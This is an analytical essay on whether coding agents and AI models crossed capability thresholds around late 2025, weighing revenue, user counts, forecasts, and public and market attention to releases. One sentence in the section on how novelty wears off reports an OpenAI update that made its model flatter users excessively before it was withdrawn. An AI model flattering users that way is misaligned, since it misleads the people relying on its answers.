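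Anthropic also charged a third as much for Opus 4.5 as for the previous Opus, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Agents reread files and test results many times, so they use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. Some programmers who had found Anthropic's strongest model too expensive to run as an agent could now afford it, and to them the improvement seemed larger than one version's.

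Agents that run longer without supervision can also be more useful, because the programmer can do something else in the meantime. But such long runs do not seem to have been typical. In early 2026, only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes, and most were much shorter, so Karpathy's 30-minute run was exceptional.

The holidays may have given people time to experiment with agents, which could help explain why so many noticed a change in December and January. Free time alone is not a good explanation, because programmers had had holidays before without reaching the same conclusion. LLM Wiki's *AI Inflection Point (November 2025)* (2026), an unsourced summary, says that many engineers recognized the change when they came back to work. Time off could also have made agents look better, because people often start small new projects in their free time, and an agent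 can help with those without understanding years of old code.

Imitation probably affected the timing as well. Willison describes posts announcing that "coding agents got good in November" as a genre, and counts one by Max Woolf, a former sceptic, among them. Each post gave other sceptics a reason to try agents again, and someone who had last tried one in the spring would notice nine months of progress all at once. So these accounts are not independent evidence of a November jump, even if every writer is honest.

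Some behavior also appears to have changed. Willison points to the public coding record of Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, which shows a clear rise after November. The rise is harder to explain as a mistaken impression, but it shows only that one person used agents more, and he could have been responding to the same posts.

The evidence fits a gradual improvement that many programmers noticed at about the same time. Anthropic's faster progress, a lower price and a good match with Claude Code probably made the change sharper for Claude users. For some of them, agents may well have become worth using that December, but the tests do not show that agents in general went from failing to working in a month.

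### Moving Bun to another programming language

Agents took on much larger jobs in 2026. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one of the best-documented cases. Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript software. Jarred Sumner had built it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage much of the memory themselves, and Bun had crashes and memory leaks. Rust, another language, prevents many such errors automatically. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to translate it.

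In May 2026 agents did the job in 11 days. Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others saw only the changes and looked for reasons the changes were wrong. Early on, the agents disrupted one another's work by running commands that hid or discarded unsaved changes, so Sumner had Claude rewrite their instructions. For most of the 11 days, he watched for problems and changed the process instead of correcting the code by hand.

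The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices, not counting Sumner's own time. That is $55,000 for each year of engineering work he thought it replaced. The new version passed all of Bun's roughly 60,000 tests before he merged it, but 19 errors that the tests had missed were found later. According to Sumner's account, which Willison quotes, Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 17 and "barely anyone noticed".

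This task suited agents unusually well. The old program defined what the new one should do, and the tests were written in a third language, so they could check both versions. Most software projects have neither advantage. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he had free use of its models.

The case is weak evidence about December because Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5, which scored 12.5 points higher on the Epoch index than Opus 4.5. When he began, he did not expect to succeed. Only trying the same job with Opus 4.5 could show whether it was already possible six months earlier.

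## Do user numbers and revenue show thresholds being crossed?

If coding agents became worthwhile for many programmers around the end of 2025, the programmers' employers should have started spending more on these agents. User counts and company accounts record such decisions as they happen, but every common measure of use is incomplete.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
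| Sign-ups | How many people tried a product | Whether they came back |
| Weekly users | How many people use it regularly | How much they use it, and use by software that calls the model directly |
| Surveys of workers and firms | Use of any AI product across the economy | Heavier use by people who already use AI |
| Quarterly revenue | What customers paid over three months | Free use, and whether prices or amounts changed |
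| Run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a yearly figure) | The latest level of spending | Whether the spending will last |

User counts also depend on how a product reaches people. By Meta's own count, Meta AI had a billion monthly users 20 months after launch, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. ChatGPT took about 44 months to reach a billion weekly users. But Meta had put its assistant inside apps that billions of people already used, and someone who taps a new button in a messaging app may not have decided that AI is worth using.

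Companies' user counts can also be higher than independent estimates. Google announced 900 million monthly users for its Gemini assistant in May 2026, while the research firm Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app, estimated 662 million.

### ChatGPT's users

The table combines figures from The News in Data with those in two Asian news reports, *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026) and DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. All the figures come from OpenAI except the one for May 2026, which is Sensor Tower's estimate.

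| Date | ChatGPT users | What the figure counts | Average monthly gain since the previous weekly figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 1 million | Sign-ups | – |
| November 2023 | 100 million | Weekly users | – |
| August 2024 | 200 million | Weekly users | 11 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million | Weekly users | 43 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million | Weekly users | 25 million |
| May 2026 | about 1.1 billion | Monthly users (estimate) | – |
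| August 2026 | 1 billion | Weekly users | 17 million |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion | Weekly users | over 100 million |
| Early December 2026 | more than 1.2 billion | Weekly users | – |

ChatGPT's growth slowed during the same months that programmers were reporting a breakthrough. According to *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026), OpenAI wanted a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but missed that target by about seven months.

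The gain of 200 million in under two months looks more like a threshold being crossed, but it may come from a change in what OpenAI counted. In September OpenAI referred to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which could include users of its other products. If ChatGPT had kept gaining 100 million users a month, it would have had about 1.4 billion by December, when OpenAI still reported only more than 1.2 billion.

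A wrong date can also create an apparent jump. The Korean report gives 500 million users for August 2025, which would mean that ChatGPT gained 300 million in the next two months. The date appears to be wrong, because OpenAI had already announced 500 million that spring.

The number of weekly users is also a poor measure of how much people use a product. In February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users. By December it had more than 100 million paying users, an increase of roughly 70%, while weekly users grew by a third. OpenAI has also reported that people send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, according to Sina Tech's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). Some of that increase may not be real if the later average leaves out people who had quit.

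### Why surveys look calmer than company accounts

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* in December 2026. The share is rising gradually, and in computing and publishing it is above 60%. AI use is more common among workers than among firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily.

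A national average for AI use rises slowly partly because industries reach their thresholds at different times. A single product can grow much faster because it starts near zero and can attract people who already use a rival. If every ChatGPT user in an office switched to Claude, Claude would gain users but Gallup's figure would stay the same.

Surveys that measure only whether someone uses AI also miss large increases in use. Suppose 250 firms out of 1,000 use AI and each spends $1,000 a month. If 20 of them start using coding agents and each raises its spending to $50,000 a month, total monthly spending goes from $250,000 to $1.23 million, but the share of firms using AI is still 25%.

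Anthropic's revenue is similarly concentrated. About 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million over the year to September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). The five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026).

User counts would have given a poor idea of Anthropic's growth. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by Emarketer, a market research firm, that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT. Yet Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI in the second quarter. Dividing that quarter's revenue by Sensor Tower's estimates of monthly users in May gives about $47 per user for Anthropic and $6 for OpenAI. These figures are rough because much of the revenue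 comes from companies that build the models into their own software.

### The revenue series

According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), OpenAI reportedly earned $28 million in 2022, which included ChatGPT's first month, and passed a run rate of $1 billion in 2023. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025.

The quarterly figures are more reliable. In October 2026 Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires before a company sells shares to the public. A November amendment listed third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, slightly more than the $16.8 billion that newspapers had reported in October. OpenAI has not published its accounts, so its figures come from press reports of what it told investors.

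| Quarter | Anthropic revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | OpenAI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | $0.8 billion | – | – |
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | about 80% | – |
| October–December 2025 | about $2.0 billion | about 40% | – |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | about 140% | about $5.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | $6.7 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | $10 billion |

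The figure for the last quarter of 2025 is the year's total of nearly $4.6 billion, reported in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026), minus revenue from the other quarters. Because the published numbers are rounded, the true growth rate for that quarter could be between about 30% and 55%. OpenAI's revenue for early 2026 is calculated from its reported growth of 18% in the next quarter.

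Run rates are more up to date but easier to misread. Anthropic's was about $81 billion on October 31. The company calculates it by scaling up usage charges from the latest 28 days and subscription charges from one month to a full year. A customer that spends $10 million in those 28 days on moving its software to another programming language, and then stops, adds about $130 million to the run rate but only $10 million to the year's revenue. Even without such one-off projects, a fast-growing company's run rate is far above its revenue over the past year. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate about twice its revenue for that year.

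Quarterly revenue can also help check a doubtful run rate. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, but OpenAI later told investors that its run rate at the end of that month was about $50 billion. At a yearly rate of $70 billion throughout September, OpenAI would have earned $5.8 billion that month. Given the quarter's total revenue, July and August would then have averaged only $2.1 billion each, less than in the spring, although OpenAI was growing. The lower figure fits the quarter much better, and the higher one may be based on a different definition.

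### Epoch AI's stacked S-curves

In August 2026, You and Bye of Epoch AI suggested that revenue surged because coding agents reached "a critical threshold" around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. They compare this to ChatGPT's launch, after which OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 but only threefold in 2024. They note that growth curves are often "a series of stacked S-curves", one for each new use of a technology. If so, revenue growth would speed up whenever AI became good enough for another large kind of work.

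They treat this as one possibility. Another is that AI revenue will keep growing several-fold each year as AI takes over more of the economy. The outcome depends partly on whether each step up in capability starts its own S-curve or the market as a whole is filling up. They also say nobody knows how many thresholds lie beyond coding, such as running large projects or doing most office work.

The shape of an S-curve provides a test. If revenue R follows a standard S-curve toward a final level K, its proportional growth rate is

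r × (1 − R/K),

where r is the growth rate at the start. When revenue reaches half its final level, its growth rate has fallen by half, and at 90% it is down to a tenth. On a single S-curve, percentage growth therefore only ever falls. If it rises, something new has begun, such as another use, a lower price or a larger supply.

Anthropic's growth fell during 2025, rose more than threefold at the start of 2026, stayed high for two quarters and then fell again. This is what we'd expect if a second S-curve began around the turn of the year. Epoch AI had independently found weak evidence of the 2025 slowdown. A model in which growth fell from tenfold to sevenfold a year in July 2025 fitted Anthropic's revenue run rate better than a constant trend.

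Combined revenue is harder to interpret, because its growth can speed up even if no company's does. Epoch AI puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026. It grew about threefold in 2024 and more than fourfold in 2025. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI about 3.4-fold. Even if both rates had stayed the same, total growth would have sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose.

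This effect does not explain the surge in 2026. If both companies had continued at those rates, their combined run rate would have reached about $77 billion by the start of August, but it reached about $105 billion. The excess came entirely from Anthropic, which was at $65 billion instead of the $34 billion that its trend implied. OpenAI was slightly below its earlier trend, at just over $40 billion.

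Growth has slowed since then. Anthropic's run rate rose by about 25% in the three months to the end of October, a pace that would multiply it by 2.4 in a year. That fits a temporary surge, though one slow quarter isn't enough to establish it. Mowshowitz (2026) expected growth to pick up again in the last quarter of the year, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

### What forecasters expected

Early in 2026, Epoch AI extrapolated Anthropic's and OpenAI's past growth to estimate when Anthropic would overtake OpenAI. It also took the companies' own forecasts from press reports.

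| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: Anthropic's run rate passes OpenAI's | August 2026, at about $43 billion | Around the end of March 2026, at very roughly $27 billion |
| Anthropic: growth in 2026 | Fourfold or less | Revenue in the first nine months was seven times that of all 2025 |
| OpenAI: growth in 2026 | About 2.2-fold | Run rate rose about 2.4-fold by the end of September |
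| OpenAI: a billion weekly users | End of 2025 | August 2026 |

The date in the first row is approximate. You and Bye put the combined run rate at about $55 billion at the end of March and report that Anthropic's had more than tripled from $9 billion, so the two companies must have had about the same run rate. Epoch AI's 90% interval ran from February 2026 to April 2027, which included the outcome. The interval reflected only the scatter in past data, and Epoch AI had warned that growth this fast often slows as companies get larger.

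Extending the trend still predicted Anthropic's growth better than the company's own forecast did. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been bolder in public, arguing in December 2025 that Anthropic's revenue might well pass OpenAI's (Fortune, 2026).

Forecasts made a few weeks ahead were much closer. Around the start of June, Anthropic projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Its actual revenue was $11.6 billion. When it made the projection, two of the quarter's three months had passed and the surge was already in its accounts.

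OpenAI gained users more slowly than it expected, while both companies' revenue grew faster than they forecast. These errors make sense if the main change in 2026 was that a limited number of customers began using AI for much more work. A forecaster who assumed that revenue per user would stay about the same would have missed that change.

### Customers who change supplier

Some of Anthropic's growth may have come from OpenAI's customers. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave Anthropic at any time. Many can probably use models from both companies. If customers had only moved from one to the other, the market as a whole would not have crossed a new threshold.

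Switching can't explain most of the surge, because OpenAI's revenue was also rising. If OpenAI had faced no competition from Anthropic and had grown by 50% in the second quarter, about as fast as it did in the third, it would have earned $8.5 billion instead of $6.7 billion. The $1.8 billion difference is about 26% of the $6.9 billion that Anthropic gained in the second quarter.

Competition probably made each company's revenue growth change more abruptly than the market's. OpenAI regained momentum in the third quarter with new models, price cuts and agents, while Anthropic's growth slowed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The two companies' combined quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 76% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, while Anthropic's slowed more sharply, from 144% to 47%.

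### Falling prices

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Revenue can therefore greatly understate the growth in use. If all of the two companies' revenue in 2025 had come from work of a fixed quality, a 4.7-fold rise in revenue would have meant about 61 times as much work. The true increase was probably far smaller, because many customers move to newer and more expensive models instead of paying less for the old quality.

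A price cut can also cause a surge in revenue, even if the model is no more capable. OpenAI released new models and cut prices at about the same time, so we can't tell from its recovery which mattered more.

Lower prices explain little of Anthropic's slowdown. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts lowered the company's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without them, and with the same amount of use, revenue would have grown about 51% instead of 47%.

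Future price cuts could matter more. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 costs customers 40% less per task than Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A customer who switches must give it about 67% more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same revenue. If businesses have plenty of work that was slightly too expensive to hand over, they will soon hand it over. Otherwise, revenue could fall while the product becomes more useful.

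### Computing supply

An AI company cannot sell more than its computers can deliver. A shortage of computing capacity could hide a sudden rise in demand, because revenue would grow only as new data centres opened. Opening a large data centre could also let the company meet a backlog of demand, and the resulting jump in revenue could be mistaken for a sign that the model had crossed a threshold.

Anthropic was short of long-term computing capacity in 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, at significantly higher prices than under its multi-year contracts. This helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic would have had little reason to pay such prices unless customers wanted more than it had planned to supply.

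The shortage may therefore have slowed Anthropic's growth in the third quarter, in which case the slowdown is weaker evidence that the S-curve for coding agents was levelling off. But Anthropic also offered discounts, which a company that can't serve all its customers wouldn't normally do. It may have offered them because OpenAI was cutting prices, or because the new models needed less computing power for each task. The published accounts don't show how many customers Anthropic had to turn away or limit.

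### Two ways to count the same sale

Anthropic and OpenAI also account differently for model access sold through cloud platforms such as Amazon's. Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through such platforms, so the difference is large enough to matter.

The difference in accounting methods probably doesn't change which company is ahead. If half of Anthropic's $17 billion in the third quarter came through cloud platforms, the platforms would have had to keep more than 80% of those sales for Anthropic's revenue, counted OpenAI's way, to fall below OpenAI's $10 billion. The method also barely affects Anthropic's growth rate as long as the share of sales through cloud platforms stays about the same. If that share rose quickly in early 2026, part of the surge could be an accounting effect, but only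 if the sales moved from customers whose purchases had been counted at a lower price, and Anthropic counts the full price either way.

### Telling a threshold from ordinary diffusion

The rise and fall in Anthropic's growth rate suggest that something new began around the start of 2026, but they don't show that its models had crossed a threshold of capability. If they had, other companies' revenue should have risen sharply when their models became equally capable. GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on both Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon. Yet OpenAI's revenue grew by only 18% in the second quarter of 2026, and Mills says its sales to businesses doubled later, in the months after July.

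General capability was therefore probably not enough. Businesses may have preferred Claude's coding style or the Claude Code program, or Anthropic may have been better at selling to them. OpenAI's coding revenue may also have surged without showing in its total revenue, because ChatGPT subscriptions grew more slowly. Separate figures for coding revenue would help settle this.

The best test would follow groups of customers who signed up at different times. Suppose ordinary diffusion within each company, as people learn what AI can do and tell their colleagues, usually doubles a customer's spending in the first six months. Customers who joined in January 2025 would then double their spending by July, and those who joined in July would double theirs by January 2026. If a new model crossed a threshold in December, both groups would increase their spending that month, however long they had been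 customers. People who had tried the product and given up would also start to come back.

A price cut or publicity could still produce such a pattern, so researchers would also need to compare kinds of work. A better coding model should raise spending on coding much more than on other tasks, whereas a general price cut should affect both. Anthropic's business customers spend less than $75 a month on average for each user who doesn't write code, according to Rijo's report on the filing. If AI crosses a threshold for ordinary office work, that average should rise sharply among existing users, even if prices stay the same and few new firms adopt AI.

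## Does public attention follow capability?

A few hundred large customers can transform an AI company's revenue without the public noticing. Public attention can also surge without a comparable gain in capability. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 caused a worldwide stir, although it roughly matched o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had first released four months earlier.

### How researchers measure attention

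Google Trends shows how often people search for a term, but only in relative numbers. It sets the highest point of each series to 100 and rounds the rest to whole numbers, as *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) explains. Separate charts for two AI models would therefore both peak at 100, even if people searched for one model fifty times as often as the other.

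Search interest is easier to judge with a familiar topic on the same chart. Stewart (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, found that in ChatGPT's first three months, Americans searched for it more often than for Taylor Swift, but only about a third as often as for the word game Wordle. Searches for Wordle had already fallen by two-thirds since spring 2022, when the game drew about nine times as many searches as ChatGPT later did.

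Words with several meanings distort search data. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) tried to track "attention", the name of a component of language models, and found that unrelated searches badly contaminated the series. "Gemini", Google's AI model, is also a sign of the zodiac. A regular user who opens ChatGPT by typing its name into Google also adds a search every time. Chatbots may also replace some searches. Similarweb, a web analytics firm, found that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google, but other research finds that people search less (Southern, 2026, *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*).

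Wikipedia publishes actual page-view counts. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) divides an article's total views over a year by its views on the busiest day to get an effective duration. An article with 500,000 total views has an effective duration of 10 days if it had 50,000 views on its busiest day, or 50 days if it had 10,000. Counting only English pages misses interest in other languages, and interest in one event can be split among several articles. ChatGPT could also have drawn readers away from Wikipedia, but *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) found significantly fewer page views in only one of 12 languages after ChatGPT's release.

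Counts of news stories show what editors chose to publish, and they depend on the search terms used. App downloads and website visits are closer to actual use, but they include people who try a product only once. Polls can represent the whole population, but pollsters rarely repeat the same question often enough to date a change. Share prices can be dated to the minute, but they reflect the profits investors expect, and other news moves them on the same day.

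These measures also influence one another. Wikipedia gets many of its visitors from Google. In ChatGPT's first weeks, search interest followed nearly the same path as news coverage, according to GDELT Project's *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search*. A rise in all three is therefore less convincing than a rise in three independent measures would be.

### Six releases compared

Studies of attention to AI cover different years and use different measures, so they don't allow an exact ranking of releases. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) has the best comparison for 2025. It counts weekly posts about five families of AI models on the social network from January 2025 to August 2026. The posts came from 17 communities interested in AI or in an academic subject, so they don't represent the general public.

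After R1's release, daily visits to DeepSeek rose from 8.2 million on January 25, 2025 to a peak of 49 million on January 28, according to Similarweb figures in TechRadar's *Exponential growth but for how long*. By January 31 they had fallen to 29.2 million. At that rate visits would have halved every four days, but the decline was already slowing.

| Release | Technical step | Size of the response | Length of the response |
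|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Small on benchmarks, larger in accuracy | More US searches than Taylor Swift | News coverage peaked after ten weeks |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Large | Daily chatbot coverage stayed below its February peak | No separate count |
| o1, September 2024 | Large, the first reasoning model | No comparable count | No comparable count |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Small beyond o1, but far cheaper | 49 million visits in a day, and the highest peak on Bluesky | Visits fell 40% in three days |
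| ChatGPT's image generator, March 2025 | Large for images, little for other tasks | Smaller on Bluesky than GPT-5's | No separate count |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | In line with the existing trend | ChatGPT's highest peak on Bluesky | Soon back to its earlier level |

News coverage of ChatGPT peaked on February 7 and 8, 2023, more than two months after its launch, according to The Decoder. Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* found that online coverage picked up in January and February. Around that time, BuzzFeed said it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft built a chatbot into its Bing search engine, and Google announced a rival, Bard. Journalists were responding mainly to what large companies were doing with chatbots, since ChatGPT had changed little.

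OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14. In the blind comparisons described earlier, GPT-4 clearly beat an older OpenAI model, while ChatGPT barely did. Yet television mentions of OpenAI and ChatGPT fell after February and recovered somewhat only in May, according to GDELT Project's *OpenAI & ChatGPT Are Fading In The News*. This count misses stories that mention only GPT-4, but there were probably few of them.

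Researchers can also attribute a peak in attention to the wrong event. *The Impact of ChatGPT on Journalism* (Sidorenko-Bautista, Cabezas-Clavijo and colleagues, 2024) compares a year of news coverage and Wikipedia visits with events in ChatGPT's history. For March 2023, it mentions the paid version, ChatGPT Plus, and its applications, but not GPT-4. The timing of a peak cannot show which event people cared about when several happened in the same month.

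The image generator also explains at most part of the rise in searches for ChatGPT. Worldwide searches for ChatGPT passed those for YouTube in April 2025, the month after the image generator's release, according to Ahrefs' *ChatGPT Gets Googled More Than YouTube, Instagram, Facebook, and TikTok* (2026). But ChatGPT had been overtaking other large platforms since September 2024.

GPT-5's high peak may be partly due to the choice of keywords. Huynh and colleagues searched for "chatgpt", "gpt-5" and "gpt5", so a post that named only GPT-4o, the model behind the image generator, did not count. Some of the attention was also hostile. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI models, found a backlash after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Some users felt they had lost a friend. A release can therefore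 attract attention because the company removes an older model, however capable the new one is.

Different measures of attention can also give different results for the same product. Google's Gemini 3 caused only a modest, brief rise in attention on Bluesky, but Gemini was the top trending search worldwide in 2025, according to Search Engine Journal. ChatGPT was not in the top ten trending searches, although people searched for it more than for YouTube. *Year in Search 2025* (Rogers, 2025) indicates that the list ranks searches by how much they rose during the year. A product that was already popular therefore has little chance of appearing on it.

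### Free access, a rival or a market crash

Free access could explain the public attention in most of these cases. Anyone could try ChatGPT and R1 without paying, while OpenAI at first offered GPT-4 and o1 mainly to paying customers. But free access can't be the whole explanation, because Meta's BlenderBot was free and attracted little interest, and Gemini 3 was free too.

Output that people can see and share may also attract attention. R1 displayed the reasoning behind its answers, which was unusual then, and the image generator produced pictures that people could post. But GPT-5, which mostly writes text, had a higher peak on Bluesky than the image generator, even though the sample included about 2,400 members of artists' communities opposed to AI, who had more reason than most to talk about the generator.

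Rivalry may explain the news coverage of February 2023, when Google and Microsoft seemed to be racing each other, and the attention to R1, which came from a Chinese company. It explains the reaction to GPT-5 less well, since much of the reaction on Reddit was about how OpenAI treated its own users.

Public interest in R1 began before the market losses. DeepSeek was already the third most visited AI site on Saturday, January 25, and US technology shares fell the following Monday. Visits peaked on Tuesday, so news of the losses probably sent more people to the site. The site's popularity also influenced the market. Investors reacted a week after the release, once figures on DeepSeek's popularity and outside analyses had circulated, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026).

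Six releases are too few to separate these explanations, especially since R1 had all four advantages at once. GPT-4 is the clearest evidence that a large technical step can come without a new peak in attention. The o1 release suggests the same, but only by contrast with R1, because there is no good count for o1 itself.

Public attention still depends partly on capability. R1 would hardly have been news if it had been cheap but poor. It cost developers about a twenty-seventh as much as o1 for each word it read or wrote, and this was remarkable because R1 was about as good as o1 in mathematics and science.

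### What investors reacted to

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost about $589 billion in market value on January 27, 2025. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this the largest one-day loss in stock market history. Taboga argues that investors were reacting mainly to the cost of DeepSeek's R1 rather than its ability. DeepSeek said that training R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A widely cited estimate for GPT-4 is $79 million. If good models needed so little computing power, companies might buy fewer chips.

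A second Chinese release makes it possible to compare the effects of price and capability. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third on an index of model performance. Like R1, it was close to the best models of its day, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. It was also cheaper than those models, but by a much smaller margin than R1 had been. Running the same set of tests cost 29% less with Kimi K3 than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 57% less than with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

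| Change in share price or index | R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| MiniMax, a Chinese AI company | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI, a Chinese AI company | not listed | −35.1% |

The overall market fell by about the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. After Kimi K3, the biggest losers were Moonshot's direct competitors, which suggests that investors saw Moonshot as another strong seller of AI and not as a threat to demand for chips. Taboga warns that companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and that in July 2026 investors were already revaluing chip shares and fighting between the United States and Iran had escalated. The comparison therefore can't show how much of either fall the models caused.

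The crash reflected a change in how investors expected R1, a cheaper model, to affect demand. Their fears also turned out to be wrong, at least over the next year. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion between April 2025 and April 2026.

Government bond yields can help test whether investors respond to AI releases. If investors expected AI to make everyone much richer, or to kill everyone, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates should rise. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined 30 major releases from November 2022 to December 2025 and found that long-term rates fell. They fell mostly around releases that forecasters on a public site treated as good news about AI progress, which suggests that bond investors respond to capability.

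*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) extended an earlier version of that study to include open models, which anyone can download. Across 47 releases, rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed models and rose by about as much around open ones. The response did not depend meaningfully on how well a model performed, how close it was to the best available or whether forecasters changed their predictions. The two studies cover different sets of models, and with only a few dozen releases, chance could have strongly affected the results. For now, bond prices are poor evidence of how large a technical step was.

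### How novelty wears off

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in American politics, using the environment as his example. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, a 1985 test of the idea, lists five stages: a problem exists but few people notice it, the public discovers it with alarm and is enthusiastic about solving it, people realize what a solution would cost, interest gradually declines, and the issue enters a "post-problem" stage. The paper found that the activity of US federal organizations peaked with public concern or just after it.

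The cycle describes attention, and opinions can last longer. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, reviewed a decade of polls and found that people had largely stopped naming pollution among the biggest problems, but that support for protecting the environment had held up.

Public attention to AI has followed only part of this cycle. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* examined 141,509 news articles from the two years after ChatGPT's launch. Coverage driven by novelty gave way to stable attention, with no sign yet of a post-problem stage. Some of the apparent decline in coverage came from a change of vocabulary. When mentions of ChatGPT and OpenAI fell in 2023, business channels began using the term "generative AI" more often, and online coverage of that term stayed high.

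Use can also keep growing while the novelty fades. In June 2023, visits to ChatGPT's website fell by 9.7%, and Fortune (2023) suggested that people might be tiring of chatbots, but ChatGPT went on to gain hundreds of millions of users. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia et al., 2026) analyzed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main forum about the product. Among requests for help, the share asking how to use ChatGPT fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while the share complaining that it wasn't working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. Posts about particular uses, such as programming, also became less common. People post about what surprises or moves them, and these uses had become routine.

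A change can be visible on the same forum long before the wider public notices it. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, or feeling attached to it, began to increase soon after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Dai and colleagues' method could have detected the rise that October. Public debate about the model's behavior started only in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that made the model flatter users excessively.

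News coverage of a technology can peak before much of the public is familiar with it. In April 2023, two months after chatbot coverage peaked, about half of American voters in a Fox News poll said they were not very or not at all familiar with programs such as ChatGPT, Columbia Journalism Review reports.

Attitudes on Reddit also changed both gradually and suddenly, though Reddit users are not a representative sample of the public. Between late 2022 and late 2025, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% to 46%, or about 0.12 percentage points a week. Around R1's release, the share of negative posts about DeepSeek jumped by 16 points, an increase that would take more than two and a half years at OpenAI's rate. R1 drew the most attention of any model, but it also had the worst change in reputation that Rahimzadeh and colleagues measured. People praised its engineering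 but complained about censorship and reliability.

### What attention can show about capability

A spike in attention after a release only somewhat raises the probability that the release was a large technical step. Suppose, as an invented example, that one release in ten is a large step, and that half of the large steps and a tenth of the other releases cause spikes. Out of 100 releases, five large steps and nine smaller ones would cause spikes, so about 36% of spikes would mark a large step. A release without a spike would have about a 6% chance of being a large step. Whatever the exact numbers, a spike is limited evidence of a large step whenever small steps are common and sometimes make news.

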